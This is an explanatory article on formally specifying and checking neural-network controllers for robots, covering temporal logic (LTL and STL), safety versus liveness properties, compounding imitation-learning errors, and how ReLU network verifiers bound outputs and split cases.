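# Specifying and checking safety and progress in neural-network controllers

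## What is a reactive system, and what changes when a neural network controls it?

A reactive system is a machine or program that continually interacts with its surroundings, such as a telephone, lift, aircraft autopilot or mobile robot. People judge it by how it behaves as it runs rather than by a final result. Its requirements therefore concern whole histories of behaviour. For example, a robot must never hit anybody, and it must eventually reach its destination. Computer scientists write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events in time. Programs called verifiers can prove facts about a neural network's outputs, but they are hard to apply to temporal requirements because they usually deal with a single decision, while a temporal requirement covers all the decisions in a run.

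### Programs that finish and systems that keep going

A payroll program reads the month's hours, works out the wages, prints them and stops. Harel and Pnueli called such programs transformational in *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (1985), and distinguished them from reactive systems, which must keep responding to repeated outside events. To specify a transformational program, it is usually enough to state which output belongs to which input, as Harel explained in *Statecharts* (1987). The behaviour of a reactive system is a usually very large set of allowed sequences of events, conditions and actions, sometimes with timing constraints.

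The idea grew out of a practical problem. In the early 1980s Harel was advising the engineers of the Lavi, an Israeli fighter aircraft. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalled asking them what happens when the pilot presses a certain button. Somebody would find the answer on page 389 of one volume, but page 895 of the other gave a different answer for when an infrared missile was locked on a ground target. By the fifth or sixth question the engineers were no longer sure, and by the eighth or ninth the air force had no answer either. The engineers knew in detail the algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, which is a transformational part of the aircraft, with an input and an output, but nobody had a usable account of how the whole aircraft responds over time.

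### A robot in a corridor

A small example can introduce the terms. A delivery robot works in a hospital corridor, represented as a row of cells. It starts in cell 0 and must bring its load to a desk at cell 9. A sliding door blocks cell 6. The door opens when something stands in cell 5, then stays open.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's cell and whether the door is open. The *observation* is what the robot's sensors measure, which is often less than the full state. Suppose the robot has a range sensor that counts the free cells ahead, up to three, and a counter for the distance to the desk. From cell 0, the observation is "three free, nine to go" whether the door is open or shut. An *action* is one move: forward, back or wait. A *policy*, or controller, maps observations to actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement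 and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines a policy more generally, as a probability for each action in each state, so the choice may be random.

A cautious programmer might write three rules: wait at the desk, go forward if at least two cells ahead are free, and otherwise back up one cell. These rules produce the following run.

| Step | Robot's cell | Door | Free cells ahead | Distance to desk | Action |
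|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | shut | 3 | 9 | forward |
| 1 | 1 | shut | 3 | 8 | forward |
| 2 | 2 | shut | 3 | 7 | forward |
| 3 | 3 | shut | 2 | 6 | forward |
| 4 | 4 | shut | 1 | 5 | back |
| 5 | 3 | shut | 2 | 6 | forward |
| 6 | 4 | shut | 1 | 5 | back |

The robot keeps doing this forever, without touching the door or reaching the desk. It therefore satisfies the requirement never to collide (a safety property) but violates the requirement to arrive eventually (a liveness property). Each row looks right on its own, because a careful robot should back away from an obstacle, so the fault is visible only in the sequence of rows.

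The sequence of states in the second and third columns is a *trace*. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) treats every trace as infinite and, if a program stops, extends its trace by repeating a state forever. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property only if every trace it can produce is in that set.

The controller and the corridor form a *closed loop*, in which each action affects the next observation, so the trace depends on both. Here, the robot's path keeps the door shut, and the robot follows that path because the door is shut.

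Two features of this controller keep it stuck. It is *deterministic*: the same input always gives the same action. A controller that rolled a die and crept forward one time in ten at "one free, five to go" would sooner or later stand in cell 5 and open the door. It is also *memoryless*, which means that only the present observation counts. With a single stored bit to record that it had already backed off once, the robot could try something else the second time. (A better memoryless rule would work too, for instance one that goes forward whenever a single cell is free.)

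### What the network computes, and how it learns

In a learned controller, a neural network replaces the three rules. The simplest kind, a feed-forward network, passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction and keeps nothing from one step to the next. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last operation, max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For example, a unit with a weight of 1.5 on the free cells, a weight of −0.2 on the distance, and a constant of −1 computes 3 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.8 in cell 3 and passes on 0.8. In cell 4 it computes 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and passes on zero. The final layer produces one score for each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Used this way, the network is a deterministic, memoryless controller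 like the one in the table.

Reinforcement learning finds the weights by trial and error. A designer attaches a number, the reward, to what happens: Santana's examples include −1 for every step in a maze, and +100 for finding a goal with −10 for hitting an obstacle. The robot runs many times, often in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected value of the return,

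G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A finite penalty discourages collisions but does not forbid them, because training maximizes expected reward. Using Santana's figures without the discount, suppose a shortcut saves five steps but ends in a bump one time in ten. On average it gains five points and loses one, so a training algorithm that works perfectly will choose it. If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the algorithm will still choose the same shortcut if it goes wrong only one time in a thousand. Discounting can further reduce the penalty's effect. With γ = 0.9, a penalty fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its face value.

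The other common method is imitation learning. An expert operates the robot, and an algorithm trains the network to reproduce the expert's action for each recorded observation.

### Reading rules and reading weights

Anybody can read the corridor robot's three rules and work out its response to any observation. A small neural network for the same job, with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs, has 4,547 weights and constants, and none of them stands for "back up if fewer than two cells are free". Engineers accept this because writing the rules by hand soon becomes impractical. A real robot has cameras and laser scanners instead of a counter that goes up to three, and, as Santana points out, somebody would have to design both the procedures that interpret the data and the mapping from those interpretations to the motors. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering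 Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe the choice as a compromise, because symbolic approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

Rules can be easy to read and still leave problems. The three rules above are clear, but the robot never arrives, and the Lavi's two volumes were also in plain language. But an engineer who has watched the robot shuffle in front of the door can find the rule responsible and change it. Engineers usually repair a network by training it further, which may change any of the 4,547 numbers and, with them, the robot's behaviour in places unrelated to the door.

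### Why a high success rate is not a guarantee

Suppose a controller chooses correctly in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour and averages 3.6 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in an hour is 1 − 0.9999^36,000, or about 97%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 3.6 million decisions. Showing this by testing, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 300 hours of running without an error, and the test would have to start again whenever somebody retrained the network.

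The weak assumption here is that errors are independent. A deterministic network gives the same wrong action every time it receives the same observation, so its errors probably cluster. It might make none for weeks, then several on an afternoon when low sun falls on the sensor. In most hours the chance of an error would then be well below 97%. Clustering also makes tests less informative, because a test programme that doesn't include such an afternoon would miss these errors. Not every error causes a collision, and many do no harm. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that testing alone cannot rule out unsafe behaviour under rare conditions or when inputs shift away from those used in training.

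A guarantee is a different claim from even a very high success rate. By Manna and Pnueli's definition, a system lacks a property if a single trace violates it, however rare that trace is. A proof can show that the property holds on every trace that starts in a given set of states, under stated assumptions about the environment.

### How a controller's own actions select its inputs

Unlike an image classifier's mistake, a controller's mistake can affect its later inputs, because it moves the robot and so changes the sensor readings. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how these mistakes compound. If a network trained by imitation errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, the chance of a first mistake within T steps is at most about Tε. That mistake can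 take the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the network may err at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that bound allows up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors had no after-effects. For the hour-long run above, it gives 129,600, which is more than the number of decisions, so it excludes nothing. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the total penalty does grow with the square of T. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner control the system, asks the expert what the right action would have been in the situations the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. The bound on the extra penalty then becomes roughly uTε, where u is the largest penalty that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately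 afterwards. For a robot, u is small in an empty corridor but may be large at the top of a staircase.

The worst case is harsher for continuous commands, such as the steering angles sent to motors. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error in operation can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when disturbances to the system die away on their own and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The proof constructs two systems that the learner cannot distinguish from its data, each with an expert whose policy would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. The result holds for smooth, deterministic, memoryless imitators that do not know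 the system's dynamics. Policies with memory or more elaborate randomness can avoid this exponential growth in error, as can plain imitation when the demonstrations are varied enough.

It is less clear how much of this happens on actual robots. Many imitation-trained robots carry out a batch of planned actions, sometimes up to a second's worth, before they use new sensor data. The usual explanation has been that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested the practice on four simulated and two real tasks in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They found that compounding errors matter, but in their experiments it usually mattered much more that the expert had acted on memory while the network received only the last frame or two. When the networks received a long enough history, those that took in new data after every action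 did best. An earlier study had found long batches useful even with an expert that used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that result came from a small training set or from an expert that failed about 30% of the time.

The same problem would arise in the corridor. A person driving the robot would back away from the door once, remember having done so, and creep forward the next time. The recording would then pair the same observation, "one free, five to go", with two different actions, and a memoryless network cannot determine which one to take.

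## How does temporal logic state that a machine never collides and eventually arrives?

Only a requirement about the whole trace can rule out the corridor robot's shuffling back and forth in front of its door. Such requirements are hard to state precisely in ordinary English. For example, "Don't hit anything on the way to the desk" doesn't specify whether the robot may hit something on the way back, or even whether it has to reach the desk. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a small formal language that removes this ambiguity, because each formula is either true or false of any given trace.

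Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted temporal logic from a logic of tenses that philosophers had developed. At the time, correctness proofs mostly dealt with programs that compute a result and stop, and Pnueli wanted to cover operating systems too, which normally never stop. The model is only a set of states, a set of allowed steps and a starting state, and Pnueli noted that it also fits programs that drive robots.

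### The operators and four requirements

LTL starts from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in each state. We can describe the hospital corridor with four: *desk* (the robot is at the desk), *hit* (it is touching a person or an object), *call* (a nurse is asking for a delivery) and *done* (the robot has just handed over a load). Formulas combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒), and with operators for time. Pnueli's paper had only "eventually" and "always". The version now in use also has "next" and "until". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a tutorial for roboticists by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), defines this version as follows.

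| Formula | Name | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at step i + 1 |
| p U q | until | q is true at some step j ≥ i, and p is true at every step from i to j − 1 |
| F p | eventually | p is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G p | always | p is true at every step j ≥ i |

F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates ¬F ¬p. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

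"Always no collision" is G ¬hit, "eventually at the goal" is F desk, and "no collision until the goal" is ¬hit U desk. Here is whether each formula holds on four short traces, where a dash marks a step at which no proposition is true.

| Trace, from step 0 | G ¬hit | F desk | ¬hit U desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: –, –, desk, desk, desk, … | true | true | true |
| B: –, –, –, –, –, … | true | false | false |
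| C: –, –, desk, hit, –, –, … | false | true | true |
| D: –, hit, desk, desk, desk, … | false | true | false |

In trace C, the robot delivers its load and then hits someone on the way back. The trace satisfies ¬hit U desk, because "until" restricts only the steps before arrival, but it violates G ¬hit ∧ F desk. A robot that crashes into the desk as it arrives, so that *desk* and *hit* become true at the same step, also satisfies ¬hit U desk. To rule out that crash, a designer can write ¬hit U (desk ∧ ¬hit).

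None of these formulas requires the robot to stay at the desk once it arrives. Nesting the operators can express this. F G desk is true if, from some step on, the robot is always at the desk. The reverse order, G F desk, is true if the robot is at the desk infinitely often, which suits a patrol that must keep returning there.

The formula G (call ⇒ F done) means "every request is eventually answered", and it is easiest to evaluate from the inside out. Suppose the trace is –, call, –, done, followed by dashes forever. F done is true at steps 0 to 3 and false from step 4 on. The implication call ⇒ F done is true at step 1 because done follows at step 3, and true at every other step because there is no call. The whole formula is therefore true. A second call at step 5 would make it false, because no done follows. If the second call came at step 2, the done at step 3 would answer both calls,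 because the formula doesn't require a separate done for each one.

The meaning of the operator X depends on what counts as a step. Tumova and colleagues give several ways to turn a robot's continuous motion into a trace. One starts a new step whenever a proposition changes, while another reads the propositions at fixed intervals. In their example, a robot has to visit the meeting room right after the kitchen, which they write as G (kitchen ⇒ X room). This works with the first method, but with fixed intervals it fails if the robot is in the kitchen for two readings in a row. With fixed intervals, the robot can also clip a corner between two readings without *hit* appearing in the trace. The order of the symbols matters too. The same example is meant to keep the robot off an epoxy floor, which should be written G ¬epoxy, but the printed condition, ¬G epoxy, excludes only a robot that spends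 the entire run there.

### What makes a requirement safety or liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided correctness requirements into safety properties, which require that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which require that something must happen. Both ideas were informal at first. According to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024), safety was rigorously defined in 1984 and liveness in 1985. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness*, where they stated both properties in terms of what can still happen after a finite part of a run.

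Let P be a property, that is, a set of traces. P is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that is past saving, so that whatever comes next, the trace violates P. It is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever past saving. With α for a finite beginning, β for an infinite continuation and σ for a whole trace:

- Safety: if σ is not in P, then σ has a beginning α such that αβ is not in P for any β.
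- Liveness: for every α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

G ¬hit is a safety property because, after a collision, no continuation can satisfy the formula. F desk is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be continued so that the robot reaches the desk. The continuation β may be any sequence of states, including one that this robot would never produce. The stuck robot's seven rows in the corridor therefore do not by themselves violate F desk, since we could add an eighth row in which it creeps forward. Showing that it never arrives also requires knowledge of the controller and the door.

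Alpern and Schneider also pointed out that a violation of safety happens at an identifiable moment, but the good thing in a liveness property need not be a single event. In G F desk, it is an infinite series of visits to the desk.

The property ¬hit U desk requires both "no collision before the first arrival", which is a safety property, and F desk, which is a liveness property. It isn't itself a liveness property, because no continuation of the beginning "–, hit" of trace D satisfies it. It isn't a safety property either, because trace B violates it, yet every finite beginning of B could still continue to the desk without a collision. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

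Their proof uses topology, but the argument can be given without it. For any property P, let S be the set of traces whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. S contains P. It is a safety property, because a trace outside S has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every continuation of that beginning is outside S too. Now let L consist of the traces in P together with all the traces outside S. A trace in both S and L must be in P, so P is the intersection of S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

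For ¬hit U desk, this recipe gives F (desk ∨ hit) as the liveness part, which is weaker than F desk but has the same intersection with the safety part, so the split is not unique. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that the system has at least two states. They separated safety from liveness because the two need different proofs. One proves safety by finding a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, and liveness by finding a measure of the remaining work that cannot keep falling forever.

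### Why collision avoidance is not enough

A robot that waits in cell 0 forever produces trace B, which satisfies G ¬hit. Lamport (2025) points out in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. An aircraft can be an exception, since it may well hit the ground if its autopilot does nothing, and whether a parked robot "collides" with a trolley pushed into it depends on the definition of *hit*. But in an empty corridor, G ¬hit can be proved for both the parked robot and the one that shuffles in front of the door, and neither is useful to the hospital. The specification has to include F desk, or a similar property, to exclude them.

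Checking progress also exposes mistakes in the model. If a typing error in the description of the corridor makes it impossible for any robot to leave cell 0, every controller will pass the collision check, including one that would ram the door in reality. A check of F desk will fail, so the engineer knows to look for the cause. Lamport recommended liveness checks partly for this reason.

### Deadlines

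The formula F desk sets no time limit, so a robot that arrives after a billion years satisfies it. Lamport conceded that this makes liveness useless in theory, but argued that it is useful in practice. Proving that a program eventually finishes is usually easier than proving that it finishes by a given time, and a program has to finish at all to finish in time. Working out why it finishes also shows what it has to do first, which helps people judge whether it will be quick enough.

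The alternative is to put the time limit into the formula. Let F≤T desk mean that the robot is at the desk at one of the steps 0 to T. If it is not, the violation is complete at step T and nothing later can repair it, so this is a safety property. The same holds for "until" with a deadline. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, unfold it into a formula that has no "until" left in it. For a limit of two steps the result is

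¬hit U≤2 desk = desk ∨ (¬hit ∧ X desk) ∨ (¬hit ∧ X ¬hit ∧ X X desk).

The right-hand side concerns only the first three states, and a longer deadline adds more terms. Hosseini and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always decide such bounded formulas when linear inequalities and case distinctions describe both the controller and its surroundings. ReLU networks can be described this way.

Many engineers still call arrival by a deadline "liveness". *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021), for example, uses the word for reaching a goal region within T steps. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, arrival by a deadline is a safety property. The difference matters when comparing results. A proof of F≤50 desk also proves F desk, but a counterexample to F≤50 desk shows only that the robot can be late, since it may still arrive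 at step 51.

The shortest route in the corridor takes nine moves, so a good controller that waits one step to let a patient pass would fail a deadline of T = 9. A larger T avoids this but makes the formula longer and harder to check.

### Loops, and approaches that never arrive

The corridor robot is in cell 3 with the door shut at step 3, and again at step 5. Its controller is deterministic and memoryless, and the door depends only on where the robot has stood, which the state already records. The robot therefore repeats after step 5 what it did after step 3, and keeps doing so forever. Computer scientists call such a run a lasso. Here, the straight part is cells 0, 1 and 2, and the loop is cells 3 and 4.

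In a finite deterministic system, every run that fails to arrive is a lasso, a path that ends in a repeating loop. The corridor has at most 18 states in which the robot is away from the desk, since there are nine such cells and the door is either open or shut. A robot that has not arrived by step 18 has been through 19 of these states, counting the one at step 0, so it has repeated at least one and is in a loop. For this system, F desk and F≤18 desk are therefore equivalent, and simulating 18 steps from each starting state is enough to check whether the robot always arrives.

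If the controller has memory, that memory is part of the state. A robot with one stored bit might return to cell 3 with the bit changed and then move differently. Hosseini and colleagues therefore count a run as a lasso only if the network's memory and the state of the surroundings repeat together.

If the surroundings can behave in more than one way, a repeated state shows only that the loop is possible. That is enough to refute F desk, because F desk has to hold on every trace. Some failing traces may have no loop, for instance if a person steps in and out of the robot's way in a pattern that never repeats. But in a finite system, if any trace fails to arrive, some lasso also fails to arrive. Pnueli used essentially this fact to show that a program can decide such questions by deleting every state in which the goal is true and looking for an infinite path through the rest.

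With continuous states, searching for lassos no longer works. Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from its goal, and each step halves the part of the distance beyond 1 metre. The distances are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, or 1 + 1/2ᵗ after t steps. If arriving means coming within 0.5 metres, the robot never arrives, although it gets closer at every step. It never repeats a state, so a search for lassos would miss the failure. (A simulation in standard 64-bit arithmetic would repeat from step 53, but only because it rounds the distance to exactly 1.) A falling distance therefore does not prove arrival. The usual remedy is to find a measure that falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

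Hosseini and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every unbounded LTL formula and every system of the kind they study, with real-valued states and neural controllers. Solvers can still settle many individual cases by finding a lasso or proving that the system stays within a safe set.

### What the surroundings must allow

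If a person may stand in cell 7 for as long as they like, no controller can guarantee F desk. A specification is realizable if some controller satisfies it whatever the surroundings do. This is stronger than being satisfiable, which requires only one trace that satisfies the specification. In the blocked corridor, F desk is satisfiable, since the person might leave, but not realizable. More training would not help, because a correct and complete check would find a violation in every network.

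The usual solution is to state an assumption about the surroundings and require progress only if it holds. Let *free* mean that nobody is in cell 7. The specification G F free ⇒ F desk requires the robot to reach the desk if the cell is free infinitely often. This assumption is slightly too weak for a robot that must also avoid collisions, because the robot may see that the cell is free and move into it just as the person steps back in. One must also assume that nobody steps into a cell that the robot is entering. Under both assumptions, and with the rest of the corridor clear, a robot that waits in cell 6 and goes when cell 7 is free will reach the desk.

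An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a bad controller can satisfy the specification by making the assumption fail or when the assumption happens to fail. Suppose a designer writes G F free ⇒ (G ¬hit ∧ F desk). If the person never leaves cell 7, the assumption fails, and a robot that rams the person satisfies the specification. Collision avoidance should therefore not depend on the assumption that the way will clear. Assuming something that the controller can prevent is also dangerous. If *open* means "the door is open", the stuck robot satisfies G F open ⇒ F desk because it never opens the door.

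Fairness assumptions are a common special case. They exclude traces in which the surroundings, or a scheduler, ignore somebody for ever. In Lamport's 1977 model of several processes sharing a computer, one possible execution always runs the same process. Lamport noted that proofs of liveness must exclude such executions, while proofs of safety can leave them in. The reason is that a collision shows up after finitely many steps, and a reasonable fairness assumption never excludes a finite beginning, since the neglected party's turn could still come. The two standard forms, for a robot that calls a hospital lift, are

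- weak fairness: F G call ⇒ G F served
- strong fairness: G F call ⇒ G F served.

Under weak fairness, the lift must eventually come if the robot keeps its call on from some moment onward. If the robot keeps cancelling and renewing its call, only strong fairness guarantees that the lift will come.

Fairness also matters for the controller that rolls a die in front of the shut door. It eventually opens the door with probability 1, but F desk does not hold on every trace, because there is a possible trace in which the die never gives the outcome that opens the door. One can either assume that every outcome with positive probability eventually occurs if the robot keeps trying forever, or require F desk to hold with probability 1 instead of on every trace.

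### A score instead of true or false

An LTL formula gives the same verdict on a robot that passes a patient at 2 centimetres and one that keeps a metre away. Signal temporal logic (STL) makes the distinction. It describes signals that vary continuously, such as positions and speeds. Its basic statements have the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is some measured margin, and its operators carry time intervals, so that F over the interval [0, 60] means "within a minute". Besides a verdict, each formula gives a trace a number, called its robustness. Tumova and colleagues set out the rules:

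- for μ(x) ≥ 0, the score is the margin μ(x) itself
- "not" reverses the sign
- "and" takes the smaller of the two scores
- "always" takes the smallest score over the interval
- "eventually" takes the largest.

A trace satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.3 metres from any obstacle, and we check its distance at four moments. The distances are 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, so the margins are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and the smallest, 0.2, is the score. The robot must also come within 0.5 metres of its goal at some point, and its distances from the goal are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 metres. The margins are −1.5, −1, −0.75 and −0.625, and the largest, −0.625, is the score. The score for both requirements together is the lower of the two, −0.625. If the robot keeps approaching the goal in the same way,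 a longer deadline raises the score towards −0.5 but never to zero.

The score is useful because small changes in a run change it only a little. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if each margin changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal, so does the score. For example, a robot's distance from a fixed obstacle changes by at most the distance the robot moves. A planned path that scores 0.2 on collision avoidance therefore remains safe if the robot strays from it by less than 0.2 metres at every moment.

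A training algorithm can also try to improve a number, but not a bare "false". Minimum and maximum are awkward for this because only the worst moment affects the result. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses a smooth variant that is still positive exactly when the formula is true, but only for formulas without "until", "or" or nested temporal operators.

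The ordinary score has other weaknesses. A robot that brushes past one patient and a robot that follows a patient closely for a minute can get the same score. If a specification combines a margin in metres with one in metres per second, which of the two is smaller depends on the units, so the designer has to scale them. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) also describes a problem for live monitoring. A monitor on the robot cannot compute the exact score of a formula about the next ten seconds in time, because the score depends on what happens during those seconds.

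Each score applies to one trace, so a guarantee requires a positive score on every trace the closed loop can produce. Tumova and colleagues note that verification is generally decidable for LTL on the finite models usually used with it, but generally undecidable for STL because its signals are continuous.

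## What question can a neural-network verifier answer?

A neural-network verifier can prove a fact about every input in a region, including untested inputs. These facts are much simpler than LTL formulas. A user supplies a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, and the verifier looks for an input that makes both conditions true.

### The verification query

The usual form, as Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, set it out, has three parts: a network N, a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. The verifier searches for an input x such that

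P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)).

The verifier returns SAT (for "satisfiable") together with such an x, or UNSAT if there is none. Q normally describes the bad outputs, so SAT means that the network violates the requirement, with x as the counterexample, and UNSAT means that the requirement holds for every input that satisfies P.

Suppose the corridor robot's network must never choose "forward" when no cell ahead is free. P would be "zero free cells, and between one and nine cells to go", and Q would be "the score for forward is at least as high as each of the other two scores". An UNSAT result would prove the requirement for every observation that satisfies P.

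Q is easy to write the wrong way round. Marzari and colleagues define it as the set of unsafe outputs, but in their example of a robot facing an obstacle, they write it as the condition that one of the turns scores higher than going forward, which is the safe outcome. Given that condition, a verifier would return SAT for any sensible network and report a harmless input as a counterexample.

P and Q usually consist of linear inequalities combined with "and" and "or", which limits what one can ask. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) notes that nobody can specify precisely when a picture shows a dog, and that the network would probably be unnecessary if somebody could. One can still require that small changes to a given picture not change the network's answer. This property, called robustness, is the one most often queried for image classifiers.

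### A network small enough to check by hand

Amir and colleagues illustrate the query with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs:

N(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(2x₁ + 5x₂ + 1) − ReLU(−4x₁ + x₂ − 2).

The requirement is that N stays below 7, so Q is N ≥ 7. If P allows every input, the input (0, 2) violates the requirement. The first ReLU receives 11 and the second receives 0, so the output is 22 and the answer is SAT.

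Now let P restrict both inputs to the range from 0 to 0.3, and let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers that the two ReLUs receive. Over this range, z₁ lies between 1 and 3.1, and z₂ lies between −3.2 and −1.7. Calculating these bounds is called *bound propagation*, and in a deeper network the verifier repeats it layer by layer. Since z₁ is always positive, the first ReLU is always active, which means that it passes its input on unchanged. Since z₂ is always negative, the second is always inactive and outputs zero. Within this box the network therefore computes 2z₁ = 4x₁ + 10x₂ + 2. Its largest value is 6.2, at (0.3, 0.3), so the answer is UNSAT.

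That answer depends heavily on P. If the inputs range from 0 to r, the largest output is 14r + 2, which reaches 7 when r is about 0.357, so a slightly larger box would have given SAT.

Bounds cannot always show whether a requirement holds. If x₁ ranges from −2 to −1 and x₂ from 0 to 1.2, then z₂ lies between 2 and 7.2, so the second ReLU is always active. But z₁ lies between −3 and 5, so the first ReLU is *unstable*, meaning it could be active or inactive. The bounds give N ≤ 2·5 − 2 = 8, which neither proves the requirement nor refutes it. This bound is too high because it combines z₁ = 5, which requires x₂ = 1.2, with z₂ = 2, which requires x₂ = 0.

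The remedy is to split the query into two cases:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, N = −z₂, which is at most −2.
- If it is active, N = 2z₁ − z₂ = 8x₁ + 9x₂ + 4, which is at most 6.8, at (−1, 1.2).

Neither case reaches 7, so the answer is UNSAT.

A network with many unstable ReLUs needs many such splits. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the splits as a search tree in which each branch fixes one more ReLU as active or inactive. The verifier recomputes the bounds after every split. If the new bounds rule out Q, it abandons that branch, and if it finds a real counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits again. Most modern verifiers use this method, known as branch and bound.

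If a combination of ReLU states is impossible in one box of inputs, it is also impossible in any box inside it. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore had the verifier Marabou carry impossible combinations from one query to the next, for instance when a user keeps adjusting a region to find the largest safe one. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

### Tighter bounds, and false alarms

Today's leading tools bound values with linear formulas instead of plain intervals. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) explains the standard construction. If an unstable ReLU receives a number z between l and u, its output lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

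In the last box, the upper line for the first ReLU is ⅝(z₁ + 3). Substituting it gives

N ≤ 1.25(z₁ + 3) − z₂ = 6.5x₁ + 5.25x₂ + 7 ≤ 6.8.

This proves the requirement without any split, because x₂ now appears in a single formula and can't take two values at once.

The space between the two lines contains outputs the ReLU never produces, so the bounds are an over-approximation. Suppose we ask whether N stays above −7 in the same box. With slope α = 0, the lower bound is −z₂, which falls to −7.2 at (−2, 1.2). That looks like a violation, but the network's real output there is 2·3 − 7.2 = −1.2. Li and colleagues call such a point a spurious counterexample. A slope of 0.1 removes it, because the bound becomes 0.2z₁ − z₂ = 4.4x₁ + 2.2, which is never below −6.6.

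In larger networks, adjusting the slopes often isn't enough, and the verifier must also choose a ReLU to split. The ReLU with the widest input range is not always the best choice. Li and colleagues compare a ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 18 with one whose input ranges from −4 to 4. At a spurious counterexample where the first receives 8 and the second receives 0, the upper line is too high by 1 for the first and by 2 for the second. Splitting the second ReLU removes the larger error, even though its range is narrower. Their method uses the errors at spurious counterexamples to choose which ReLU to split.

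A verifier is *sound* if it returns UNSAT only when no counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every query. A method that computes bounds without splitting is sound but incomplete, which is why the bound of 8 was inconclusive. Adding splits makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU is fixed, only a linear problem remains. Programs that only search for counterexamples can return SAT but can never justify UNSAT. Even a complete verifier may run out of time, and a timeout is not evidence for either answer.

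### How hard the problem is

Fifty unstable ReLUs give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is in NP because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a verifier that was fast on every query would solve all of them quickly.

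The translation from 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP, shows why. The 3-SAT problem is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 if this clause is true and 1 if it is false. A network's input could also be 0.5, so each variable needs a second term, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether some input makes all these terms zero is then the same as solving the original 3-SAT problem.

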